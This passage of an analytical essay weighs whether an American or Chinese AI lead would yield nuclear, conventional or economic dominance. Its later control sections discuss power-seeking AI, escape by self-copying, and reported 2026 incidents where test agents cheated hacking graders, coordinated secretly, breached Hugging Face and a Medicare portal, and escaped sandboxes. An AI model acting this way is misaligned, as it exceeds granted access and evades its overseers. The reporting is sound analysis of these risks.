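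Fearon mostly treats a first strike and missile defense as alternatives, though a leader would probably use both. Suppose the attacker destroys each of the 200 weapons with 99 percent probability and intercepts 90 percent of those that survive. Interception raises the chance that none gets through from 13 percent to about 82 percent. In peacetime, very few governments would accept the remaining 18 percent risk of losing at least one city. A government that already expected a nuclear war might accept it, so an imperfect first-strike capability is dangerous even if it never produces dominance.

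**Command systems.** A country with the lead in AI might instead break into the computers and radio links that carry a launch order. Fearon recommends disconnecting these systems from outside networks much more rigorously, and protecting the necessary radio signals with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper. Crews could also load a missile's targets in advance, so that the missile needs no instructions after launch. He adds that cutting communications would probably disarm a country only for a while, so the attacker would have to follow up with bombing or a change of government.

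Physical isolation can fail. The Stuxnet computer worm reached Iranian centrifuges on an isolated network, probably on a USB drive. An AI could also try to blackmail or deceive the people who operate a command system. Fearon admits he has no answer if an AI could reliably control minds, and suggests that in such a world nuclear security might not be among the five biggest problems. This is fair, but an AI might need only a few compromised technicians to undermine the system, and a defender could not be sure that none had been compromised.

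The countermeasures also create risks. A country that fears losing contact with its missiles may give officers, or machines, more freedom to launch them. Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. A follower could thus keep its deterrent but become more likely to start a nuclear war by accident.

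### Where the RAND authors disagree

Fearon's conclusion applies to well-protected nuclear forces, and protecting them takes time. Other contributors to the RAND collection disagree about how much time there will be. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union had many years to work out the rules of nuclear deterrence. Karl Mueller of RAND doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks armies and economies will then need more than a few years to absorb it.

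Brundage's evidence for rapid change comes mainly from AI companies, where the ranking of the best models can change in a few weeks. Fleets and missile forces change much more slowly, so a rival would usually have more warning of a new model's military effects than his comparison suggests. Cyber operations are the exception, because a model could affect them almost as soon as it was ready.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, disagrees with Brundage about the danger of rapid AI progress. She expects AGI in 15 to 30 years and thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before it, when governments can only guess what their rivals have. In her view, faster and more open progress would shorten that period, and AGI could then help leaders forecast how a crisis might escalate. She concedes that a country might gain from keeping its system secret. If so, that country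 could use the same forecasts to pressure its rival, and the stability Kreps hopes for would depend on both countries having similar tools.

Mueller focuses more on what leaders believe. A government might think its rival was close to being able to carry out a disarming strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that unfounded fears of a first strike could make countries quick to use force in a crisis. So even if Fearon is right about the weapons, the people who command them may not be reassured, and some may consider a preventive attack.

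Fearon has a better case than Aschenbrenner on whether a lead of up to a year or so would remove a rival's nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner's argument requires several difficult technologies to work at once, in secret, on the first attempt. The effect of a lead of several years in superintelligence is harder to judge, because Fearon's countermeasures are designed for weapons that people can already imagine. He criticizes the assumption that AI could have any power the laws of physics permit, since no policy could protect against such an opponent. Rejecting that assumption is reasonable for planning, but it doesn't show that weapons no one has imagined are impossible.

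### Wars over less than survival

Nuclear threats are most believable when a country's survival is at stake. They are less believable over distant or less important territory, so an AI lead could matter more there. In Fearon's example, better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon expects AI to offer similar advantages to whichever army uses it well first.

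He guesses that advanced AI will favor the defender once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground while sensors track them. Hacking could also discourage attacks if neither side can trust its own equipment. A one-sided lead is more worrying, because a country that could find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling its enemy's communications would have a large advantage in conventional war, at least briefly. A brief advantage might be enough for China to take Taiwan, or for the United States to prevent it, without either country dominating the other.

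### What early access to Mythos Preview was worth

Claude Mythos Preview is the best public example of a temporary lead in a militarily useful ability. Selected partners received it in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in mid-July, still failed every browser attack in the British and American government tests.

The advantage over China lasted at least three months after the April release, or four to five months if Z.AI's unconfirmed claim to have matched the model in August is right. These estimates rely on the dates when models became known, so the actual lead could have been different if an intelligence agency secretly had its own model.

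The value of the advantage depends on how its holders used it. A defender who repairs a flaw keeps the benefit after rivals get equally good models, while an attacker can use a flaw only until someone repairs it. A spy who gets in early, however, may be able to leave a hidden way back. Finding thousands of flaws, as Mythos Preview and its users did, is easier than repairing them. Nobody outside China's government knows how many its hackers had already found.

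Some of the benefit also went to rivals. If Anthropic's partners fix a widely used browser or operating system, Chinese users become safer too. The United States would have gained a larger relative advantage by keeping the flaws secret, but its own companies and hospitals would have stayed exposed.

The published tests targeted a browser and a simulated company network, which are very different from an isolated nuclear command system. They suggest that a lead of a few months in hacking can be valuable for espionage, for fixing security flaws and perhaps for the opening days of a war, but they don't yet support the claim that such a lead could disarm a nuclear power.

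### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For just over four years, only the United States had the most powerful weapon ever made. That lead was much longer than any the United States or China has had in recent AI.

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Japan announced its surrender six days after the second attack. Historians still disagree about how much the surrender owed to the bombs and how much to the Soviet Union's entry into the war against Japan. After the war, the American monopoly on nuclear weapons probably made it easier for the United States to bring most of its troops home while still discouraging a Soviet attack on Western Europe. This is hard to prove, because nobody knows whether Stalin would otherwise have attacked.

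The American nuclear monopoly did not let Washington dictate to Moscow. Communist governments took control across Eastern Europe, including Czechoslovakia in February 1948. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin that June, the United States supplied the city by air for almost a year and did not try to break the blockade by force. Stalin also rejected a postwar American plan, apparently the one for international control of nuclear technology. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, he did so because he realized the Soviet side would be outvoted. The monopoly also did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb, which it did sooner with help from spies in the American program.

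One reason is that the United States had very few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. A reader of Grace's post thought that attacks on Soviet cities could still have given the United States world domination. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities might only have led it to overrun the rest of Europe.

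American leaders were also unwilling to kill millions of people in peacetime for an uncertain gain. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to have fewer such inhibitions. According to Dialogue Review's account of his view, people tend to refuse a bet that would either double everything they have or wipe it out, but an artificial system might accept it. But if a government still makes the decision, the human reluctance remains.

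An AI advantage might be easier to use than the American nuclear monopoly was. A country can copy software faster than it can make plutonium, and leaders might be more willing to disable a rival's computers than to bomb its cities, because far fewer people would die. But physical weapons would still take time to build, and China, unlike the Soviet Union in 1945, already has a nuclear deterrent. On balance, the comparison favors the sceptics, because the United States had a longer lead over a rival with no bomb and still could not, or would not, stop it from catching up.

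### Whether AI is an all-or-nothing technology

Scott Alexander draws a different lesson from the bomb in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023). He argues that being first to develop electricity, cars and computers made a few inventors rich but barely changed the balance of power. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not, and there was no slightly worse version that could destroy half a city. Stealth bombers come in better and worse versions, so America's enemies had planes that were slightly worse and slightly easier to detect. Alexander thinks AI is normally like the stealth bomber, so a country two years behind would still have AI, though a weaker version.

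Alexander makes an exception for a takeoff so fast that AI gains enormous powers almost overnight, because a rival six months behind could then face technologies it cannot counter. He doubts this will happen, since compute often limits progress and test scores so far don't show such an acceleration. He also thinks that a takeoff this fast would leave the winner no time to make its AI safe, so nobody, including the winner, would be likely to survive.

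His advice to treat most technologies as gradual is sound, but whether a technology is gradual or all-or-nothing doesn't determine who will dominate. None of the weapons that won the Gulf War was all-or-nothing. Iraq also had tanks, aircraft and sensors, but they were worse, and the combined difference was enough to destroy its army. The atomic bomb was as close to all-or-nothing as a weapon can be, yet the United States could not control the Soviet Union during the four years when it alone had the bomb.

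Gradual progress can also have sudden effects. Kimi K3 was only a few months behind the best American models on cyber tasks, but it failed every browser attack, while they succeeded in about half. That difference matters to a defender, who is much safer when an enemy can almost break in than when it can. Alexander's example of GPT-3 and GPT-4 misses this because a customer can still use a slightly worse chatbot, but a slightly worse exploit may not work at all.

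AI would become a full race if some level of ability let whoever reached it first stop everyone else from reaching it. A model might do this by breaking into a rival's data centers and repeatedly corrupting its training runs, even with the rival's nuclear weapons intact. The rival would then have to decide whether to treat the sabotage as an act of war, and it could still threaten nuclear retaliation. Governments could check whether AI is approaching that level of ability by testing whether a new model can enter a well-defended data center, remain undetected for months, and get back in after the defenders have removed it.

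## Whether invention or widespread use brings economic power

Because economies pay for armies, an AI lead that made one country much richer than its rival could change the balance of power over a few decades, even if it never disarmed the rival. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the country that invents a technology often gains less from it than the country that uses it most widely. If he is right, a few months' lead in frontier models matters much less than how widely factories, hospitals and offices use them.

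### Ding's theory

General-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more useful. Ding thinks a country gains more when such a technology changes all its industries than from dominating one new industry, because one industry is a small part of a large economy. Earlier scholars explained the rise of great powers by their dominance of "leading sectors", which are new, fast-growing industries.

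A country's productivity gain from a technology is roughly the share of its economy that uses the technology multiplied by the productivity increase for each user. Suppose one country has the best version, which makes users 20 percent more productive, but only a fifth of its economy adopts it. That country gains 4 percent. A rival with a worse version, which makes users 15 percent more productive, gains 9 percent if three fifths of its economy adopts it.

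Adoption is slow because organizations have to change before they benefit. When American factories first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The main gains came decades later, after factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor.

Ding attributes differences between countries mainly to "skill infrastructure", the education and training that give many people the engineering skills a technology requires. In industrializing Britain, mechanics' institutes taught workers in evening lectures. In the late 19th century, Germany had outstanding chemists and dominated the chemical industry, but the United States took over economic leadership, which Ding credits to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry.

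### Japan's lead in electronics

The Japanese case Ding describes is the closest parallel to the present, because many Americans feared Japanese technology in the 1980s as they now fear China's. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, and by 1988 they sold about half of the world's semiconductors. If economic power came from dominating leading sectors, Japan should have overtaken the United States. Instead, Japan's growth stalled in the 1990s, while growth in American output per hour rose from about 1.5 percent a year between 1973 and 1995 to nearly 3 percent over the next decade.

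Ding's explanation is that computers spread faster and further through the American economy than through Japan's. American universities created computer science degrees and trained many software engineers, whom companies in many industries could hire. In Japan, computers changed service industries too little to raise productivity much. Even in the United States, the gains took years to appear. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere "but in the productivity statistics". Ding also tests statistically whether software skills are linked to computer use in a larger group of countries.

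In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on the book, David Kang of the University of Southern California offers a simpler explanation: Japan had too few people. With about half of America's population, it needed twice America's output per person to match its total output. Kang also blames Japan's reluctance to reform. He calculates that Japan's economy grew about 1 percent a year from 1990 to 2019, to $6.2 trillion, and would have reached almost $11 trillion at 3 percent.

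Ding answers that Japan was a serious challenger, because its output per person peaked at about 85 percent of the American level in the early 1990s and its total output at 71 percent. These figures can't both be measured in the same prices, because Japan had half of America's population, so 85 percent of the output per person would have given it only about 43 percent of America's total. The 71 percent probably reflects the very strong yen of the time, so Kang is right that Japan was unlikely to become the larger economy. But population doesn't explain why Japan also stopped catching up in output per person, and Ding's theory offers an explanation.

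Japan led in televisions and memory chips, but American companies led in microprocessors and software, which were closer to the general-purpose technology itself. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, consider Japan's case strong support for Ding because Japan led important industries without spreading the technology. The case shows that a country can dominate profitable industries and still fall behind, but not that leading in the general-purpose technology brings no advantage. It is also a weaker guide to AI because America's position in frontier AI today is more like its own position in computing than Japan's in electronics.

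### What the reviewers dispute

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure which technologies are general-purpose until they have spread. Ding replies that researchers can get an early indication by counting how many fields use a technology's vocabulary in their patents. The objection matters less for AI than for most technologies, since people on both sides of the argument about racing expect AI to have uses almost everywhere.

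It is harder to say in advance which schools and institutions will work. Wei and Solingen complain that Ding infers that institutions are good from the fact that diffusion succeeded, which risks making the theory circular. Ding concedes that he does not specify which institutions are right, and says that only their function has stayed the same from one industrial revolution to the next. He suggests that decentralized systems may respond better to changing demand for engineers, but leaves this for others to investigate.

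Drezner also finds too little politics in the book. New technology creates losers, who may resist it, and governments sometimes take their side. Wei and Solingen give the example of the Trump administration's efforts to block renewable energy. They also ask whether the causation could run the other way, with ambitious or warring states spreading technology because they want power. Ding's theory still explains why adoption matters despite these objections, but it is less reliable for predicting who will adopt fastest.

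Ding does predict, though, that the United States is better placed than China. China does well on research spending, papers and patents, but he finds that it lags in software engineering and in companies' use of digital technology. He thinks Washington could waste this advantage by concentrating on stopping leaks to China and turning away Chinese students, who add to the supply of American AI engineers.

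Ding's book appeared before China's main program for spreading AI. Chinese government is also less centralized than many outsiders assume. Williams (2025) notes in *Winning the Defining Contest* that local governments provided two thirds of China's science and technology funding in 2022. The city of Hefei alone manages 12 specialized investment funds. But Hefei has mostly backed new industries such as electric vehicles and quantum computing, which is the leading-sector approach that Ding criticizes. Falling revenue from property and taxes also threatens this local funding.

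### What AI Plus promises

The State Council (2025) published the AI Plus plan on 26 August 2025. It covers science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The plan calls for AI in farm machinery, medical diagnosis, schools and city services, and for training workers to use it. It also supports open-source models and AI-native companies, which build their operations around AI from the start. Much of this matches Ding's advice.

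The best-known targets are a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030 for "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents. Elsewhere the State Council counts connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables among these devices. But it doesn't say whether the percentage refers to people, households, companies or devices, or how often someone must use a device for it to count. The Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), is even less definite because its targets cover applications "such as" these devices and agents, so officials could add other products later.

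Sources disagree about what China's AI adoption target measures. CGTN's *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster, describes it as adoption of smart terminals. Digital Watch's *China sets 10-year targets for mass AI adoption* treats it as a share of the population, which would mean nearly a billion people using AI by 2027. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, treats it as a share of the economy and predicts that the plan will not work.

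Whether China meets the target could depend on which measure is used. Suppose every new phone has AI features and people replace a quarter of their phones each year. AI phones would immediately make up 100 percent of sales, but only half of the phones in use after two years. The share of companies that had reorganized their work around AI might still be close to zero.

Local officials have good reason to choose an easy measure. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) promises more than 70 percent by 2026, a year before the national deadline, and more than 80 percent by 2027. China Electronics News (2025), a trade newspaper, calls 70 percent by 2027 an optimistic estimate, even though it counts connected cars and smart homes.

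A related plan for factories has targets that are somewhat easier to check. According to CSET's translation, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, officials will select 1,000 companies as examples for others to follow. They also want three to five general-purpose AI models in "deep" use across manufacturing, though that term is open to interpretation.

A shortage of money may hinder the program more than problems of definition. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organization, reports that experts consider current projects superficial and expect cash-strapped local governments and weak venture capital to slow adoption. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, adds that many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit. It recommends judging the program by output per worker in each industry, which would test Ding's theory better than any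 penetration rate.

### How widely people and companies use AI

No single number shows whether China or the United States is ahead in adoption. The China Internet Network Information Center, a government body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about 37 percent of the population. In the same month, the Pew Research Center reported that 34 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT. The similar percentages are weak evidence that the countries are level, because the Chinese figure covers every generative AI product, while the American one covers only ChatGPT and leaves out children. Neither figure shows whether people used AI for work or had tried it only once.

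Figures for companies depend just as much on the question asked. In mid-2025 about 9 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. When the bureau later asked about use in any business function, the share was almost twice as high. Such a survey counts a company as an AI user whether one employee drafts letters with a chatbot or the whole firm has changed how it works. It also gives each firm equal weight, so it can miss heavy use at a few very large employers.

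In 2024, China installed far more industrial robots than the United States, but at roughly the same rate in proportion to its manufacturing workforce. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted 295,000 new robots in Chinese factories that year, or 54 percent of the world total, and about 34,000 in American ones. China has more than 100 million manufacturing workers, and the United States has about 13 million. Many of the new robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI, so the count mostly reflects experience with automation, though that experience could still help. Williams writes that China is concentrating on large-scale use of robots to protect its advantage in manufacturing, while American companies automate more slowly.

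Chinese models are also popular with developers abroad. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, found that Chinese models accounted for 17 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with about 16 percent for American models. These figures exclude closed models such as Claude, and downloads are a poor measure of use, since one copy might serve a million customers and another might never run.

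Graylin's figures from OpenRouter, where most of the top models were Chinese, measure actual use, but mainly by developers who like to switch between models. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider, and OpenRouter doesn't record that use. Chinese open-weight models therefore have a large share of the market among developers who want cheap models they can modify, but their share of all AI use worldwide is unknown and probably much smaller.

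### If AI can do the work of adoption

Ding's examples come from technologies that people had to install and learn to operate. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be different because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. An AI agent might connect a hospital's old databases, rewrite its software and teach the staff to use it. If an agent could do this well, its developer could run thousands of copies for other customers.

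This would also make skills less important than they are in Ding's theory. A country short of engineers could use AI engineers instead, if it had enough chips to run them. Compute and access to the best models would then matter more compared with universities, and that would favor the United States.

But much of the delay in adoption comes from negotiating with staff, satisfying regulators and reorganizing departments. Suppose a company needs two years to build a new system and three for these other steps. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, the project still takes 3.2 years, down from five. AI-native companies could avoid part of this delay because they have no old departments to reorganize, but they would still need customers, licenses and, in many industries, buildings and machinery. AI will probably spread faster than electricity did, though perhaps not within the few months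 that now separate the leader from its followers.

An inventor could also keep more of the gains by refusing to share its best systems, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It could then use a private model to design medicines or materials and sell the products. Because a patent can last 20 years, a company that had the best research model to itself for six months could profit from its discoveries long after rivals had equally good models.

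Withholding a model also slows adoption at home. If American laboratories let only a few partners use their best systems, most American companies would have to work with weaker ones, and some would choose Chinese open-weight models. Withholding makes the most sense for research and other work that a few organizations can do for everyone. For ordinary office and factory work, the country gains more when many companies have access.

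### Who keeps the profit

When several companies sell nearly identical models, customers choose the cheapest, and prices fall toward the cost of running them. Open-weight models speed this up because any company with enough chips can run the same model and compete on price. The profit then goes to whoever controls something scarcer. In 2026 that included Nvidia, and it could also include companies with loyal customers or data that no rival can buy. Users also gain because they get the service for less than they would have paid.

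Inventors have usually kept very little of the value they create. The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators captured about 2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

How much a country gains from inventing AI first depends on how much of the value the inventing companies keep. Suppose AI creates $100 of value, two countries each account for a quarter of its use, and all the companies that invented it are in one of them. If those companies keep 2 percent, their country gains $2 in profit and a quarter of the remaining $98, or $26.50 in total, while the other country gains $24.50. The $2 advantage is worth about as much as a two-percentage-point increase in a country's share of use. If the companies keep 30 percent, the totals are $47.50 and $17.50, and the advantage rises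 to $30.

Nordhaus's estimate of the share of a technology's value that innovators keep is an average over many technologies, and a company with the only superintelligence could charge far more than the typical innovator. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the share will vary by type of work. Models are close to interchangeable for everyday writing and programming, where Chinese developers charge much less. In the summer of 2026, no other models matched the best American ones at advanced mathematics and hacking, so their owners could charge more for that work.

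Williams says low prices are also part of Chinese strategy and thinks cheap, accessible models could erode American leadership by winning users abroad. These models may gain China influence without earning much money, since developers can download open-weight models without paying their creators. China could still benefit if those users later bought Chinese cloud services, chips or robots, or if cheap models made Chinese factories more productive.

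### Countries that build no frontier models

Most countries will buy or download their AI. According to Ding's theory, they can still benefit economically from it. They avoid the cost of training frontier models and can choose between American and Chinese suppliers. AI Singapore, a government-backed program, has built versions of its Southeast Asian language model on both Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. China's State Council promises to help developing countries build their AI capabilities.

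Prosperity does not always bring power, however. Switzerland is richer per person than the United States but is not a great power. A country that adopts AI well could become wealthy and still have little say over which models exist or what they cost. It would also collect less tax on the developers' profits, since most developers would be abroad.

Widespread use of AI could leave some countries worse off. The Philippines and India earn a lot from call centers and office work for foreign companies, which might use AI instead. Both countries could gain from using AI in their own hospitals and farms, but the people who lost their jobs would not automatically share in those gains. China faces a similar risk at home. In *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer suggests that China might be the first country to face the social and labor-market effects of rapid adoption. If so, fast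 diffusion could create opposition that later slows it down.

Depending on a foreign supplier has its own risks. A government that rents an American model can lose access overnight if the company or the US government changes the rules. A government that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it indefinitely, but will fall behind if the developer stops publishing new versions. Running either kind of model requires advanced chips, and the American export rule of November 2026 has left Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia with less control over their access to these chips.

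## Whether the builders would control the system

The military and economic benefits of a lead depend on the fourth of the five steps, which is that the builders control the system. If a superintelligent system escaped control, the country that built it could suffer as much as its rivals. Rendall and colleagues write that such a system "might itself become the hierarch", meaning the power at the top of the international order. It would then matter little whether the builders were American or Chinese, because neither government would decide what happened next.

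### The argument from loss of control

The argument has five premises:

1. People can build AI far more capable than themselves.
2. The builders can't be sure what goals its training has given it.
3. Power, resources and survival are useful for almost any goal, so the system will probably seek them.
4. Once the system is far more capable than people, they can't stop it.
5. The harm would not stay in the country where the system was built.

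The second premise is about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train models with rewards that only approximate what they want, and capable models often find unintended ways to earn those rewards. Rewards also depend on what a model does, which reveals little about its goals, because many different goals could produce the same good behavior in training and very different behavior afterwards. Tests are less reassuring than they used to be, because the leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes act differently.

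The system could harm people without hating them. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with a person in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill. They also think a superintelligence could avoid being switched off by copying itself across the internet or persuading people to leave it running. They cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its source code to foreign governments and offer to help them dominate the world. If it did, international rivalry would help the system spread, since a country that was far behind would have the most reason to accept.

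Each premise after the first is open to doubt. Some philosophers think a superintelligence would arrive at the values that ideally rational people would hold. Rendall and colleagues answer that this view is contested and that a system could know what was right without acting on it. They also cite Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat at all. In a survey that year, 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043 at 50 percent or more. But a system can seek power and fail to get it, so the survey is weak evidence about whether people could stop such a system.

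That is also the hardest premise to test, because no superintelligence exists. It is most plausible if AI's abilities grow very fast. If they grow over many years, developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems and use models they trust to monitor the others.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a slower way to lose control, in which every system does what its users want. Competition pushes companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to AI, until people can no longer take them back. A country's laws could make more difference here, for example by reserving certain decisions for people, but the country would have to accept falling behind rivals without such a rule.

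### How much a careful builder could help

The usual reply is that control is a matter of degree. If a more careful builder is less likely to lose control, and one country's builders are more careful than the other's, location matters after all. How much it matters depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose care halves the odds of losing control:

| Risk with a careless builder | Risk with a careful builder | Reduction |
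|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96% | 2 points |
| 50% | 33% | 17 points |
| 2% | 1% | 1 point |

How careful the builders are, and therefore which country they work in, matters most if controlling a superintelligence is somewhere between fairly easy and nearly impossible. Reducing the risk of losing control by even one percentage point would be very valuable because the harm could reach everyone, but it would be a weak reason to accept large new risks to be first.

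The table also leaves out the second builder. Suppose the risk is 10 percent when an American company builds a superintelligence and 20 percent when a Chinese company does, and that both eventually build one. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one system escapes control is

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28

The result is the same whichever company goes first. An American lead lowers the total risk only if the United States uses the time to stop China from building a dangerous system, help China build a safer one, or prepare defenses against it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that risks from AI can arise at many stages, including long after someone has built the first AGI.

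A careful leader would have an advantage over a careful follower, because researchers may need the most capable models to study how such models fail and to help with alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, list this among the better arguments for racing. The leader would see new kinds of failure first and could warn everyone else, though it would still need to leave itself enough time to fix them.

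### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not given the agents internet access or a way to contact each other, but according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, about 1,200 of them had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of those later joined the attack. OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate, and two METR employees and a Redwood Research contractor wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's own report concluded that without proper safeguards, agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

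The attack grew out of the agents' attempts to cheat on a set of hacking tests, some of which were impossible. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with incidents six months earlier, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The investigators had too much material to read in the time available, so they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have caught it.

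In an earlier incident, in June, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and reached files that were not public. OpenAI says it learned of this only in August and that the agent compromised no private information, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026). The company told the Australian agency in September.

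Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told members of parliament in October that OpenAI's agents had accessed data in at least five Australian government websites. The company had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that this "was not good enough". He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without an email from OpenAI.

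Other companies had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured tests. It later told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government sites. Meta also reported that a model had escaped a test environment.

In these incidents, leading American developers did not fully control their own systems, including systems they were testing specifically for dangerous abilities. The effects can also cross borders. In the Medicare breach, the agent reached Australian government files, although Australians had no say in how a company in San Francisco ran its tests.

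The incidents are much weaker evidence that control will fail once AI is more capable. Moon (2026) notes in *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* that the American cases involved misconfigured tests and either unreleased models or lowered safeguards. Companies can correct a bad configuration. People also stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were trying to satisfy an automated scorer, and nothing published so far suggests that they had a lasting plan to gain power.

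However, these systems were far weaker than a superintelligence, and OpenAI still took about two months to notice one breach. That breach was clumsy, so OpenAI has not shown that it could detect a skillful one. The incidents should therefore raise estimates of the risk somewhat, mainly because they show how poorly companies monitored agents that they already knew could hack.

Chinese models can behave in the same way. Researchers at Frontier Security, an American company, say that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment designed by the UK AI Security Institute (The Straits Times, *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*). The model did not try to attack anyone outside. Counting known incidents would be a poor way to compare the two countries, because American laboratories run more agents and have more capable models, which gives them more opportunities for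 serious failures. They have also disclosed several failures, and nobody knows how many failures Chinese laboratories have not disclosed or not noticed.

### Which country's laboratories take more care

Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories are less careful. It writes that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It gives no comparable count for American laboratories, and a laboratory can run tests without publishing them. But outsiders cannot check unpublished tests, so it is fair to criticize the Chinese laboratories for publishing so little.

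Anthropic also cites a test by CAISI, the US government's testing center. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. R1-0528 dates from May 2025, but later results are similar. An independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction far more often than leading American models. The founder of Frontier Security said that Kimi K3 also lacks the necessary guardrails, which makes it "a very good hacking model".

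All of these results are about misuse, which is a different problem from control. A model resists misuse if it refuses to help a criminal, and its developers control it if it does what they intend and they can stop it when it doesn't. A model that obeys every request, including terrible ones, may be dangerous and still be fully under its developers' control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do, came from a company whose public models refuse many harmful requests.

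The figures of 94 and 8 percent are at best indirect evidence about loss of control, and they don't mean that a Chinese laboratory would be 12 times as likely as an American one to lose control of a superintelligence. A company that spends little on preventing misuse may also spend little on alignment, since the same staff and managers often handle both. But a company could neglect refusals because it wants to please developers, and still work hard to make its models reliable.

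Chinese laboratories' preference for open weights affects both problems. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, which makes misuse easier. If the model turned out to have a dangerous flaw, the developer could warn people but couldn't switch off or repair their copies. But open weights also let outside researchers look inside a model, and they helped after the July attack. Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to analyze the intrusion because more restricted American models were less useful, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

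Chinese regulators have given loss of control more attention than the laboratories' publications suggest. In May 2026, three government bodies issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. Under the policy, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, and users should keep the final decision. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which would be the first in the world, according to Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI.

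In September, TC260, the standards committee under China's internet regulator, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). One of its five principles is to prevent loss of control, and an appendix covers the risks of agents. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to predict and control it. This is close to what American researchers say about an intelligence explosion. However, the framework also calls innovation and development the first priority, and its advice is less specific than a rule requiring a laboratory to stop training under stated conditions.

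A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman has also called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). But Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as a powerful technology that ordinary regulation can manage, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, and, unlike Anthropic, they have not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Tse says experts in the two countries largely agree on what the risks are but differ on how to describe and rank them.

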